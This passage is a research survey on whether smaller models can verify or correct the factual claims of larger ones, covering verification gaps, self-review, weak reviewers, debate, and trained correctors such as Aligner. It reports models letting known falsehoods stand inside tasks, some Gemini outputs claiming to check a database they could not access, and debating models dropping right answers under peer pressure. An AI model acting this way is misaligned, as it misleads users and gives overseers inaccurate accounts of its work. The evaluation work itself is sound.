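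When asked for facts from the less well covered records, Nano usually declined to answer, which was sensible because it would almost certainly have been wrong. But when the researchers asked it to verify a statement about the same records, it never declined, and neither did any other model they tested. Some Gemini outputs described checking a database, though as far as Davidson and colleagues know, the models had no access to one. Anyone who picks a small corrector because it declines questions it can't answer should therefore test whether it also declines to judge claims it can't assess.

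With more thinking, the OpenAI models accepted more statements, both true and false. When reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. Its ability to answer barely changed. Calderon and colleagues reported that thinking improved recall, but they compared it with no thinking at all, so most of the benefit may come from the first small amount of thinking.

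*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives examples of confident but unsupported verdicts. In one, a small Qwen model named Chad as the North African country with a plain green flag. The correct answer was Libya, whose flag was plain green until 2011. Chad's flag is blue, yellow and red, but a larger Qwen model acting as judge agreed that it was "a single solid green rectangle" and passed the answer. The judge reversed its verdict when it could see search results.

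### Why the two studies disagree

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues found a large one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the facts in Natural Questions may be so well covered that the models' ability to answer had already caught up with their ability to judge. This can't fully explain the difference, because the Qwen-2 models got most of the questions wrong. It could explain part of it if those models knew some of the facts outright, knew nothing about the others, and had partial knowledge of only a few.

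The falsehoods the verifiers had to reject probably matter more. In Song and colleagues' test, they were the model's own mistakes. A model gives a wrong answer because it rates that answer as likely, and it uses the same faulty memory to judge the answer. Davidson and colleagues made their falsehoods by altering true figures, moving basketball scores by up to ten points and share prices by up to 2%. Nothing in particular makes a model rate the resulting numbers as likely. They note that the choice of falsehood affects the outcome, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is.

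Under Song and colleagues' gap, a verifier gets credit only for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. If all 128 answers are wrong, as must often happen with facts a model never learned, a verifier that rejects them all earns nothing. Under Davidson and colleagues' measure, the same verifier would get full marks for those rejections.

Neither study asked a weaker model to judge a stronger model's factual errors. A weak corrector may be less likely to accept those errors than its own. But they also differ from random alterations, because they are the falsehoods that were most plausible to a better-informed model.

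### The mistakes that strong generators make

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come closer. They had fifteen models each judge answers from all fifteen, on maths problems, college-level knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. The models rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The trend also held for the knowledge questions. Zhou and colleagues compared only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the trend can't be only because strong models fail on harder problems.

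They attribute the trend to how the solutions read. Weak models contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, which a verifier can spot without knowing the answer. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is internally consistent. A second model searched the wrong solutions for surface errors and did find fewer in those from stronger generators.

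If this carries over to facts, it is another reason to expect a corrector's repair rate to fall as the generator improves.

Zhou and colleagues also examined why verifiers reject correct answers. Verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared the two, so when their own was wrong, they mistook the correct one for an error. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained an error of this kind. A less knowledgeable corrector is especially prone to this. If it misremembers a date, for example, the generator's correct date will look wrong. On the hard knowledge questions, verifiers' accuracy at judging answers stayed flat even as their own ability rose.

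They also found that when the generator was strong, the small Qwen2.5-7B improved the results nearly as much as GPT-4o did. This is weak support for small correctors, because neither model helped much. The knowledge questions were also multiple-choice, many of them need reasoning as well as recall, and the verifiers saw the generator's full argument.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had several models answer 500 items from Natural Questions. Other models then judged the answers, sometimes seeing only the answer and sometimes seeing the generator's reasoning too. One of the generators was DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model that got 46.4% right, and some of its judges were far smaller. Among these studies, this setup comes closest to having weak verifiers judge a strong generator's natural factual errors.

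Tu and colleagues report each kind of mistake as a share of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers instead gives the rates that someone designing a corrector would want.

| Judge of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers | Wrong answers doubted, answer only | Right answers doubted, answer only | Wrong answers doubted, with reasoning | Right answers doubted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
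| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 8% | 37% | 22% |

In the answer-only columns, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, doubted more than three-quarters of a much larger model's errors and a quarter of that model's true answers. Judges were told to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge that is unsure about everything it never learned will catch most errors but also doubt many true answers. Doubting an answer is a weaker step than calling it false, so a corrector that acted only when it firmly believed a claim was false would probably introduce fewer errors but miss more existing ones.

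More than half of DeepSeek's answers were wrong, which makes all the judges look better than they would with a more accurate generator. If they doubted true and false claims at the same rates for a generator 95% of whose claims were true, then out of 1,000 claims Qwen3-8B would doubt 39 false ones and 246 true ones. Even GPT-4o would doubt 41 false claims and 57 true ones.

When shown the reasoning, the three small judges went from doubting most of DeepSeek's errors to accepting more than nine in ten. GPT-4o did little better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fewest errors, but it also began to doubt more of the right answers.

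These figures fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation, though not in a simple way. When Qwen3-8B saw only the answers, it doubted 50% of its own errors and 43% of those by the larger Qwen3-32B, as they would predict. But it doubted 77% of DeepSeek's, and Llama and GPT-4o also doubted DeepSeek's errors more often than those of the Qwen models, for reasons that aren't clear. When the judges could also see the reasoning, the order reversed for the stronger ones. GPT-4o doubted 71% of Qwen3-8B's errors and 13% of DeepSeek's. So a strong generator's mistakes may be hard to catch much more because of the surrounding text than because of the wrong answers themselves.

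In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues took reasoning written by Qwen3-8B and added four true but irrelevant sentences at the beginning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted as a judge fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's share fell from 49% to 18%. Putting the same sentences at the end lowered acceptance less, to 86% and 39%. Replacing the true sentences with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, so truth did affect the judgments. But the judges also treated smooth writing as evidence that the answer was right.

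A post-hoc corrector usually reads each claim inside a fluent paragraph, which can make the claim more persuasive. Having the corrector judge extracted claims on their own would remove most of that persuasion, but Tu and colleagues' figures suggest that it would also make the corrector doubt many more true claims. For a generator with 95% precision, again holding the rates fixed, Qwen3-8B would doubt about 5 false claims and 16 true ones if it could read the reasoning. If it saw only the bare claims, it would doubt 34 more false claims and 230 more true ones.

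## Experiments in which models review answers from memory

A corrector has to decide which claims to doubt and what the final text will be. Some experiments run the whole review and count the wrong answers it corrects and the correct answers it makes wrong. In the simplest ones, a model answers a question, reads its own answer and may change it, so there is no difference in knowledge between author and reviewer.

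### A model reviewing its own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some studies reporting large gains from self-review had used the true answer to decide when to stop. The review ended as soon as an answer was right, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and the damage rate had to be zero.

Under this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues replaced the reviewing model with random guesses. A wrong first answer leaves four options, so two guesses correct half the errors and raise the score to 87.9%. Four guesses would raise any model's score to 100%. For GPT-4, guessing scored 91%, compared with 85.5% for the model's own review.

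Without the true answers, the gains disappeared. GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one round of review, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. On grade-school maths, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds, and it changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89% on a sample of the same problems. The test closest to factual recall was HotpotQA, which the models answered without documents. GPT-4 fell from 49% to 43% on it, but on only 100 questions.

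The wording of the review prompt explains some of this. Llama 2 started at 62% on the maths problems and scored 43.5%, 46.5% or 58% after one round of review, depending on the prompt. A request to find problems can suggest to a model that there are some.

Yang and colleagues used a more neutral approach and asked the question again. Here are some of their results, converted into repair and damage rates, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects.

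| Model | Right before review | Repair rate (k) | Damage rate (h) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 49.6% | 11.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 83.8% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 85.0% |
| GLM4-9B | 63.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 13.1% | 5.1% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 47.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 47.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo corrected half of its errors, but its accuracy still fell. Qwen-Max's accuracy rose even though it corrected less than an eighth of its errors, because it kept nearly all its right answers. The correction rates also overstate how well the models can correct errors. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that drops a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. A model correcting a wrong date in a biography has no short list of options to guess from.

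Yang and colleagues then tried one prompt that encouraged Llama 3 8B to be critical and another that encouraged it to be confident. The critical prompt raised its repair rate on MMLU from 13.1% to 26%, but also raised its damage rate from 5.1% to 28.9%, which would lower its score to about 54%. The confident prompt cut the damage rate to 1%, but also cut the repair rate to 2%. They found it very hard to improve both rates at once with prompts or worked examples.

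Small models can be especially bad at judging when to change an answer. Han, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, trained six models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to check their own answers. On 500 elementary science questions, Vicuna-13B labeled 97.2% of its answers correct, but only 33.8% were. CuteGPT-13B flagged most of its answers as doubtful. It corrected 25% of its wrong answers (78) and made 29% of its right answers wrong (54). Its accuracy rose only because it had started at 37.2%, with more wrong answers than right ones.

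### What newer models have changed

These models are old, and newer ones review themselves better, at least when the answer can be checked. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was SAT, which asks for true and false values that make a logical formula true, and whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected nearly three-quarters of its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the SAT problems.

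Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that need both knowledge and reasoning, are more relevant to factual correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.2% before review and 35.4% after. Dividing the changed answers by the number initially wrong or right shows that it corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review helps only a model that starts below about 37% accuracy. Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 2.5 points, because only 11% of its answers were right initially. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that a second attempt would be unlikely to repeat.

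On multiple-choice reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did much better, with a damage rate of 3.5% and a repair rate of 25%. However, it was already 84% accurate and gained only a percentage point. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review to fix. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) provides some direct evidence that models can do this. The researchers planted errors in models' maths working, and every model they tested showed some ability to recover, including models not advertised as reasoning models.

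Both results concern errors that can be found by checking the answer, unlike a misremembered date. When self-review succeeded on *MatSciBench*, it mainly caught wrong formulas (28.6%), slips in calculation (25.1%), conceptual errors (24.2%) and misread questions (15.2%). Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how checkable the answers were in each part of one reasoning test. Review helped more on the more checkable parts, and it gave almost no benefit or made results worse on parts that needed little reasoning and offered little to check, such as recommending films.

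### When the two models differ in ability

A different reviewer might catch errors that the generator misses in its own work. In a test from *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), GPT-4 corrected 8% of its own wrong maths solutions, 26.9% of GPT-3.5's and 37.5% of Llama 2 70B's, possibly because its own errors came from harder problems. However, GPT-4 was stronger than the other two models, and it reviewed only wrong solutions.

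Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran the closest direct test of a weaker model correcting a stronger one. They took twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and formed 48 pairs, twelve each for maths, knowledge, coding and reasoning. The two models in a pair differed in accuracy by 0.5 to 39.6 points. Each model answered every question alone, then read the other's full answer, with instructions to keep it if it was correct and fix it if it wasn't. The reviewer's version became the final answer. This gave 96 combinations, half with the stronger model as reviewer and half with the weaker. Programs graded all the answers, and the Qwen3 models had their extended thinking switched off.

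Most studies compare the final score only with the generator's. Zhang and Shrestha also compared it with the score the stronger of the two models achieved alone. When the stronger model reviews, these comparisons can point in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's maths score by 33.2 points, but Qwen alone scored 6.4 points higher still. On average, a stronger reviewer improved on the generator by 7.6 points but ended 3.1 points below its own solo score, which it beat in only one of the 48 cases. Zhang and Shrestha cite a similar result by Xiang and colleagues for commercial coding models, in which Claude's review raised Codex's score from 71.6% to 89.7%, while Claude alone reached 91.4%.

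When the weaker model reviewed, the generator was the stronger model, so the two comparisons are the same. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average. It fell significantly in 22 of the 48 cases, rose significantly in eight and showed no clear change in the other 18. Significant falls occurred in 10 of the 13 cases where the models were at least 14 points apart, but in only 12 of the 35 closer ones. The largest loss was in coding, where review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 12 points.

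The table below sorts the questions by which model was right when answering alone, and gives the share of all questions in each group.

| Right when answering alone | After review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Right | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Both | Wrong | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Only the generator | Right | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Only the generator | Wrong | 1.8% | 2.5% |
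| Only the reviewer | Right | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Only the reviewer | Wrong | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Neither | Right | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Neither | Wrong | 29.1% | 30.6% |

Adding up the last column gives the weaker reviewers repair and damage rates of about 7% each. The generators were right on roughly 60% of the questions, so more answers could be damaged than repaired. At these rates, review would help only a generator that was wrong more than half the time. The stronger reviewers had almost the same damage rate but repaired over 22% of errors.

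Weaker reviewers did most of their damage on questions they had got wrong when working alone. They changed about one in seven of the generator's right answers to wrong ones on those questions, but fewer than one in twenty on questions they had also got right. Zhang and Shrestha found that weaker reviewers kept the generator's answers about as often in pairs with a large gap as in close pairs. But only the generator was right on 30% of the questions in the large-gap pairs, compared with 14% in the close pairs, so a similar loss rate did about twice as much harm. A corrector that knows less can therefore do more damage because it meets more true claims it can't confirm, even if it rejects them at the same rate.

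### The exception for knowledge questions

Review by weaker models left average accuracy almost unchanged (+0.1 points) on the knowledge questions, which came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy rose significantly in five of the twelve pairs and fell significantly in four. These are the study's most encouraging results for using a weaker model to correct facts.

But the generators in those pairs got about 39% of the questions wrong. The weaker reviewers corrected around 10% of the errors and made around 6% of the right answers wrong, and those two effects cancel at about that level of accuracy. If the rates stayed the same for a generator that was right 95% of the time, the reviewers would lower its accuracy by about five and a half percentage points. The rates would change somewhat, though. A better generator's errors would probably be harder to correct, and the reviewers might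 spoil more or fewer of its right answers, depending on how persuasively it wrote.

The questions were also multiple-choice, which gives a reviewer alternatives to compare, and many require reasoning as well as recall.

### Why reviewers waste their headroom

In every pair, always picking the right answer when either model had one would have improved on the stronger model's accuracy, by 7.5 points on average. That is larger than the roughly 3% that Goel and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues found between large and small models, partly because Zhang and Shrestha chose half of their pairs for having a large possible gain.

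When the two models answered separately and only the reviewer was right, the final answer after review was correct only 40% of the time if the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% if it was the weaker. When the final answer was wrong, it was usually the generator's original answer. After a weaker model's review, even a perfect judge choosing between the original and revised answers could have raised accuracy by only 2.8 points.

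One maths problem was to count the natural numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors. There are 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 when working alone, but when it reviewed Llama's answer, it wrote down the correct limit for the primes, copied Llama's incomplete list and answered 10.

A control experiment by Zhang and Shrestha suggests that reviewers abandon right answers because they have read the generator's answers, not simply because they are asked to look again. Under the same prompt, reviewers kept 99.8% of the relevant right answers in maths and 91% in knowledge when shown their own answers, but 65% and 44% when shown the generator's. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer before considering the generator's didn't help, because it had already seen the generator's answer and often committed to that.

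A weaker reviewer, though, is often right to follow the generator. Zhang and Shrestha showed each reviewer its own solo answer beside the generator's, without saying which was which. On questions where exactly one of the two was right, the stronger reviewers improved greatly. The weaker ones got worse, falling from 70.8% right under ordinary review to 62% or 57.7%, depending on the order of the answers. Always accepting the stronger model's answer would have scored 73.2%. When the weaker models could see their own answers, they chose more of their right ones but also many more of their wrong ones.

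The results for successful weak reviewers support the same conclusion, since these reviewers succeeded by leaving right answers alone. Among pairs of similar ability, those that improved on the generator and those that harmed it had similar headroom and adopted about the same share of the reviewer's right answers (23% and 25%). But the successful pairs kept 92% of the right answers that only the generator had, while the harmful pairs kept 72%.

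Letting a model think at length may reduce the damage. In a small check on 500 maths problems, three Qwen3 models of different sizes reviewed one another with thinking switched on. All were 96% to 98% accurate alone, and every combination ended within one point of the stronger model, so reviewing did little harm but also little good. Across the six combinations, reviewers kept 47 of the 48 right answers that only the generator had found, but gave the right answer in just 24 of the 48 cases where only the reviewer had found it alone. The models were nearly equal in accuracy, and maths gives a reasoning model plenty to check, so a small model reviewing dates from memory could behave quite differently.

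Zhang and Shrestha did not test the leading commercial models, long factual answers, or correctors trained for the task. Trained correctors might learn to intervene more selectively than a prompted model.

### Weaker voices in a group

A weaker model can lower accuracy even when it doesn't write the final answer. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that accuracy can fall as a debate goes on, even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones. Models often gave up right answers after reading another model's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them. Zhang and Shrestha cite a study by Kasprova and colleagues of models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in which the smaller models had more influence on how the others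 changed their answers.

The number of models that hold an answer also affects the outcome. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports on groups of models solving logic problems. A model that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When facing a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Several weak correctors with the same misconception could therefore persuade a better-informed generator to abandon a true claim. A single corrector could create the same pressure if it sends its objection back and lets the generator decide.

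Debate can lead a group to abandon a right answer even when its members are equally knowledgeable. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of copies of one model either debated or revised their answers separately. With Ministral, separate revision gave the right team answer on 100 maths problems where debate didn't. On 96 of those problems, at least one copy had been right in the first round of debate, and on 56 a majority had been.

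Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of truth. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with reflection by each model alone and found that debate produced limited gains in accuracy and more cases in which every model ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The models' votes became less independent over repeated rounds, so a unanimous answer from three models could be little better evidence than one model's answer.

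Adding models to a debate can still improve accuracy. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), increasing the group from two models to six raised accuracy on a maths test from 53.4% to 56.6%, whereas extra rounds of debate added little. The benefit may come more from having extra answers to choose from than from the debate itself. On grade-school maths, Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%, while a debate using the same number of answers scored 83%.

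### Knowing the fact and leaving the error

A reviewer can also know that a claim is false and not correct it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 false statements and presented each to eight models, both alone and as part of a routine job with a background, a required output format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. Chen and colleagues call it correction suppression when a model corrects the statement on its own but goes along with it in the job.

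| Model | Corrected when alone | Corrected within a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

Suppression rates across the eight models ranged from 19.3% to 89.6%, and four exceeded 80%. These figures may overstate how often a single request would trigger suppression, because each statement had up to ten task versions. The median number of attempts needed ranged from one to four across models. The instruction against extra comments also encouraged suppression.

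Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal states to test whether the task had stopped it from noticing the errors. The false words produced nearly identical states in both settings, and the model assigned them about the same probability. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a word's probability doesn't show whether the model recognised it as false. Better evidence that the knowledge was available came from restoring the corrections. Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected and when it complied, then added that difference while the model was writing. This raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%.

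A corrector therefore needs to know a fact to correct it from memory, but knowing it isn't enough, because the instructions also matter. A model asked to tidy up an answer and return only the edited text is in much the same position as the models that let the false statements through. A model explicitly told to check each claim should do better, although Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

Their results also show an error that a less knowledgeable corrector might catch. A strong generator sometimes repeats a user's false statement even though it has the knowledge to reject it. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, corrected 96.3% of the statements when it saw them alone, the same share as GPT-5.1. If it were told to look for false claims in GPT-5.1's finished answers, it might flag many of the errors that GPT-5.1 had failed to correct. But every statement in the test was false, so a model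 that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how many true statements Llama would have wrongly rejected.

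## Small models trained to rewrite the answers of larger ones

A prompt can make a reviewer change more claims or fewer, but it rarely improves both the repair rate and the damage rate. Training might do better, because a corrector shown thousands of answers alongside their corrected versions could learn which claims to change and which to leave alone. It could also learn to make up the facts it lacks.

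### How Aligner learns to correct

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to rewrite other models' answers. They then applied each corrector to the answers of eleven models, including GPT-4, without further training. The correctors see only the question and the answer, so they rely on what they learned in training to correct facts.

The training data consists of triples: a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions from public sets and had open models such as Alpaca-7B, Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2 chat models answer them. People then wrote 27% of the corrections, GPT-4 wrote 43% and Llama2-70B-Chat wrote 7%. (Editors left an answer alone if it already met the project's principles, which may account for the rest.)

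Honesty was one of those principles, but the prompts for the two model editors were instructions to remove harmful content, use no external information and change as little as possible. An editor following them would leave a wrong date unchanged. The human annotators had more freedom, because they first made each answer harmless and then wrote a more helpful version. Aligner therefore probably learned mostly about safety and helpfulness from the triples, and little about fixing facts.

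Training minimises the loss

L(φ) = −E[log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x)]

where μ_φ is the probability that a corrector with parameters φ gives to the reference correction, and E is the average over all triples. Ji and colleagues justify this loss by considering the generator and corrector as one system. If π(y | x) is the chance that the generator gives answer y, the chance π′ that the system ends up with y_c is the sum of μ_φ(y_c | y, x)·π(y | x) over every answer y the generator might give. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

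−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x)

The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss without requiring access to the generator's weights.

This loss rewards the corrector for reproducing the reference, whether the reference keeps a true date, fixes a false one or introduces a new mistake.

Ji and colleagues first gave the model a warm-up on triples whose "correction" was the original answer, so that it learned to copy before it saw any real corrections. They tried warm-ups on 2% to 50% of the data and found that the step improved the final corrector, though the best amount was hard to determine. The idea is promising for factual correction, because copying keeps a corrector's damage rate low. But they judged the warm-up by helpfulness and harmlessness on two sets of safety questions, so their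 results don't show how many true claims the corrector preserved.

They also found a direction in the corrector's internal states that tracks how heavily it edits. Adding more or less of it moved the output almost linearly between plain copying and extensive rewriting. Someone with a strong generator could use this to reduce the editing, but that would probably lower the repair rate along with the damage rate, as the confident prompt did for Llama 3 8B.

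### Does it copy when it should?

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Aligner on responses already labelled harmful or harmless. They counted a response as left alone if the output overlapped heavily with the input. They also tested their own 2-billion-parameter corrector, built on IBM's Granite, which first classifies each response and then rewrites only those it classifies as harmful. The rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report. Aligner's rates are ranges because they used three measures of overlap.

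| Set of responses | Aligner rewrote, harmful | Aligner rewrote, harmless | Granite flagged, harmful | Granite flagged, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 86–90% | 16–22% | 78% | 2% |
| BeaverTails | 79–85% | 23–31% | 67% | 8% |
| SafeRLHF | 80–87% | 48–59% | 77% | 24% |

Even after training that included unchanged answers, Aligner heavily rewrote between a sixth and more than half of the harmless responses. A heavy rewrite can keep every fact, so these figures don't measure how often Aligner damaged an answer. They do show that a corrector trained this way often rewrites answers that don't need fixing. Wrong facts are usually harder to spot than harm, so a small model would probably be even worse at judging when to leave facts alone.

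The Granite corrector changed far fewer harmless responses but missed more harmful ones. The two models differ in their training and in how Azmat and colleagues scored them, so the explicit yes-or-no step may not fully explain the difference. Like *FactCorrector*, the Granite model judges and rewrites in separate steps. Aligner does both in a single pass, so it produces no separate verdict that someone could inspect or overrule.

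### The TruthfulQA results

Ji and colleagues tested honesty mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The scores of some of the generators changed as follows:

| Generator | 2B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.7% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Claude 2 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +0.5% |
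| Llama2-70B-Chat | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.3% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +1.2% | +1.7% | +1.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | +5.1% | +3.2% | +6.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | +10.0% | +11.8% | +16.9% |

Alpaca-7B, one of the weakest generators, gained the most from the largest corrector, while GPT-4, the strongest, got slightly worse with each of the three correctors. This pattern is familiar, though all of these generators are long out of date.

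Llama2-70B-Chat is the exception, gaining 9% to 11% even though it was at least five times the size of any of the correctors. Shorter answers don't seem to explain the gain. The correctors shortened its long answers by about a quarter on average, but they shortened the answers of the 7B and 13B chat models by about as much, and those models gained only 1% to 4%. The reason for the gain isn't clear, but I would not read it as evidence that the correctors knew more.

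Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner adds no extra hallucination when it corrects answers. Their test is too narrow to support such a general conclusion, because it covers popular myths rather than the rare facts that a small model is likely to lack.

The scores are also net changes. If they are wins minus losses over all 817 questions, which is how Ji and colleagues scored helpfulness, GPT-4 had ten fewer correct answers after the 7B model's corrections. If 600 of its answers were right beforehand, the corrector could have made anywhere from 1.7% to 38% of those wrong. Ji and colleagues don't report this damage rate.

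It is not even clear whether the corrector helps or hurts GPT-4's answers. In a separate check of the 2B corrector on questions from other datasets, GPT-4's honesty score rose by 0.9% with GPT-4 as the judge and by 1.1% with human judges. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, also rose for every generator; with the same corrector, they rose by 0.7% for GPT-4 and 3.7% for Vicuna-13B. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to the corrector's tendency to copy the original answer when a question is unlike its training data. That would fit the earlier finding that weak reviewers succeed mainly by leaving right answers unchanged.

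Aligner also adds material. It made GPT-4's answers 61% longer on average and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's. Some of the added text is advice and sympathy, but any new factual claims came from the smaller model's memory, and a score for the whole answer doesn't show how many of those claims were true.

Azmat and colleagues also used TruthfulQA's questions, and their judges preferred Aligner's version 76% to 91% of the time. But neither panel of judges checked whether the answers were true. One chose the response that was free of harmful content, and the other, made up of models, scored general quality.

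### What a 250-million-parameter corrector can add

Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, report that LMCOR, a corrector with 250 million parameters, improved the output of PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion. LMCOR reads the original input and up to five candidate outputs from the large model, then writes a final version.

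LMCOR did this on grammar correction, restaurant descriptions and one-sentence news summaries. For a fourth task, translation, the generator was a smaller model. None of these tasks requires much stored knowledge, since the input includes the restaurant's details or the news article. LMCOR contributed familiarity with the task, gained from between 35,000 and 204,000 training examples, while PaLM had seen at most five examples in its prompt. On the restaurant descriptions, LMCOR raised PaLM's score for overlap with human-written references from 45.6 to 53.4, but a model of LMCOR's size trained on the same examples scored 52.8 without PaLM's help.

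LMCOR could also combine good parts of different candidates, but this helped less. On the restaurant task, giving it several candidates instead of one added 0.6 points to that score. On the summaries, the small model alone slightly outscored LMCOR, and Vernikos and colleagues suspect that PaLM's poor candidates hurt LMCOR's performance.

In grammar correction, LMCOR did worse than PaLM alone when trained on only 1,000 examples, and it needed about 10,000 to match PaLM.

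Vernikos and colleagues trained the grammar corrector on the output of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, then used it to correct the output of smaller and larger versions. The scores combine precision and recall, with more weight on precision.

| Generator | Alone | Corrected, one candidate | Corrected, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
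| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

The corrector raised the smallest generator's score by about 13 points and left the largest's unchanged. When it was given only one candidate answer, the setup closest to ordinary post-hoc correction, it lowered the largest generator's score by almost two points. So a skill learned from examples, like knowledge, can stop helping once the generator is good enough. The problem is worse for facts, because no set of training examples covers every fact a later answer might contain.

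### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the answer while it is being written. The generator writes a sentence, a small model copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the corrected version. The small model is trained with the same kind of loss as Aligner, but it predicts one corrected sentence from the question, the text so far and the original sentence.

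In this arrangement, the stronger model does more of the work. In maths, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by about 3.5 points. A 70-billion-parameter corrector did about as well after fifteen rounds of correction, so most of the ability must have come from the generator. A small correction at the right step was enough for the generator to finish the solution correctly.

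Feeding corrections back to the generator could make its facts more or less accurate. If the corrector removes a false claim early on, the generator won't build on it. But if the corrector wrongly changes the year Glover Teixeira won his title, the generator may write the rest of the biography around that year and make further errors. A corrector that reads only the finished answer can't cause these further errors. Lou and colleagues tested helpfulness, harmlessness and maths, so their results don't show how often either outcome would occur.

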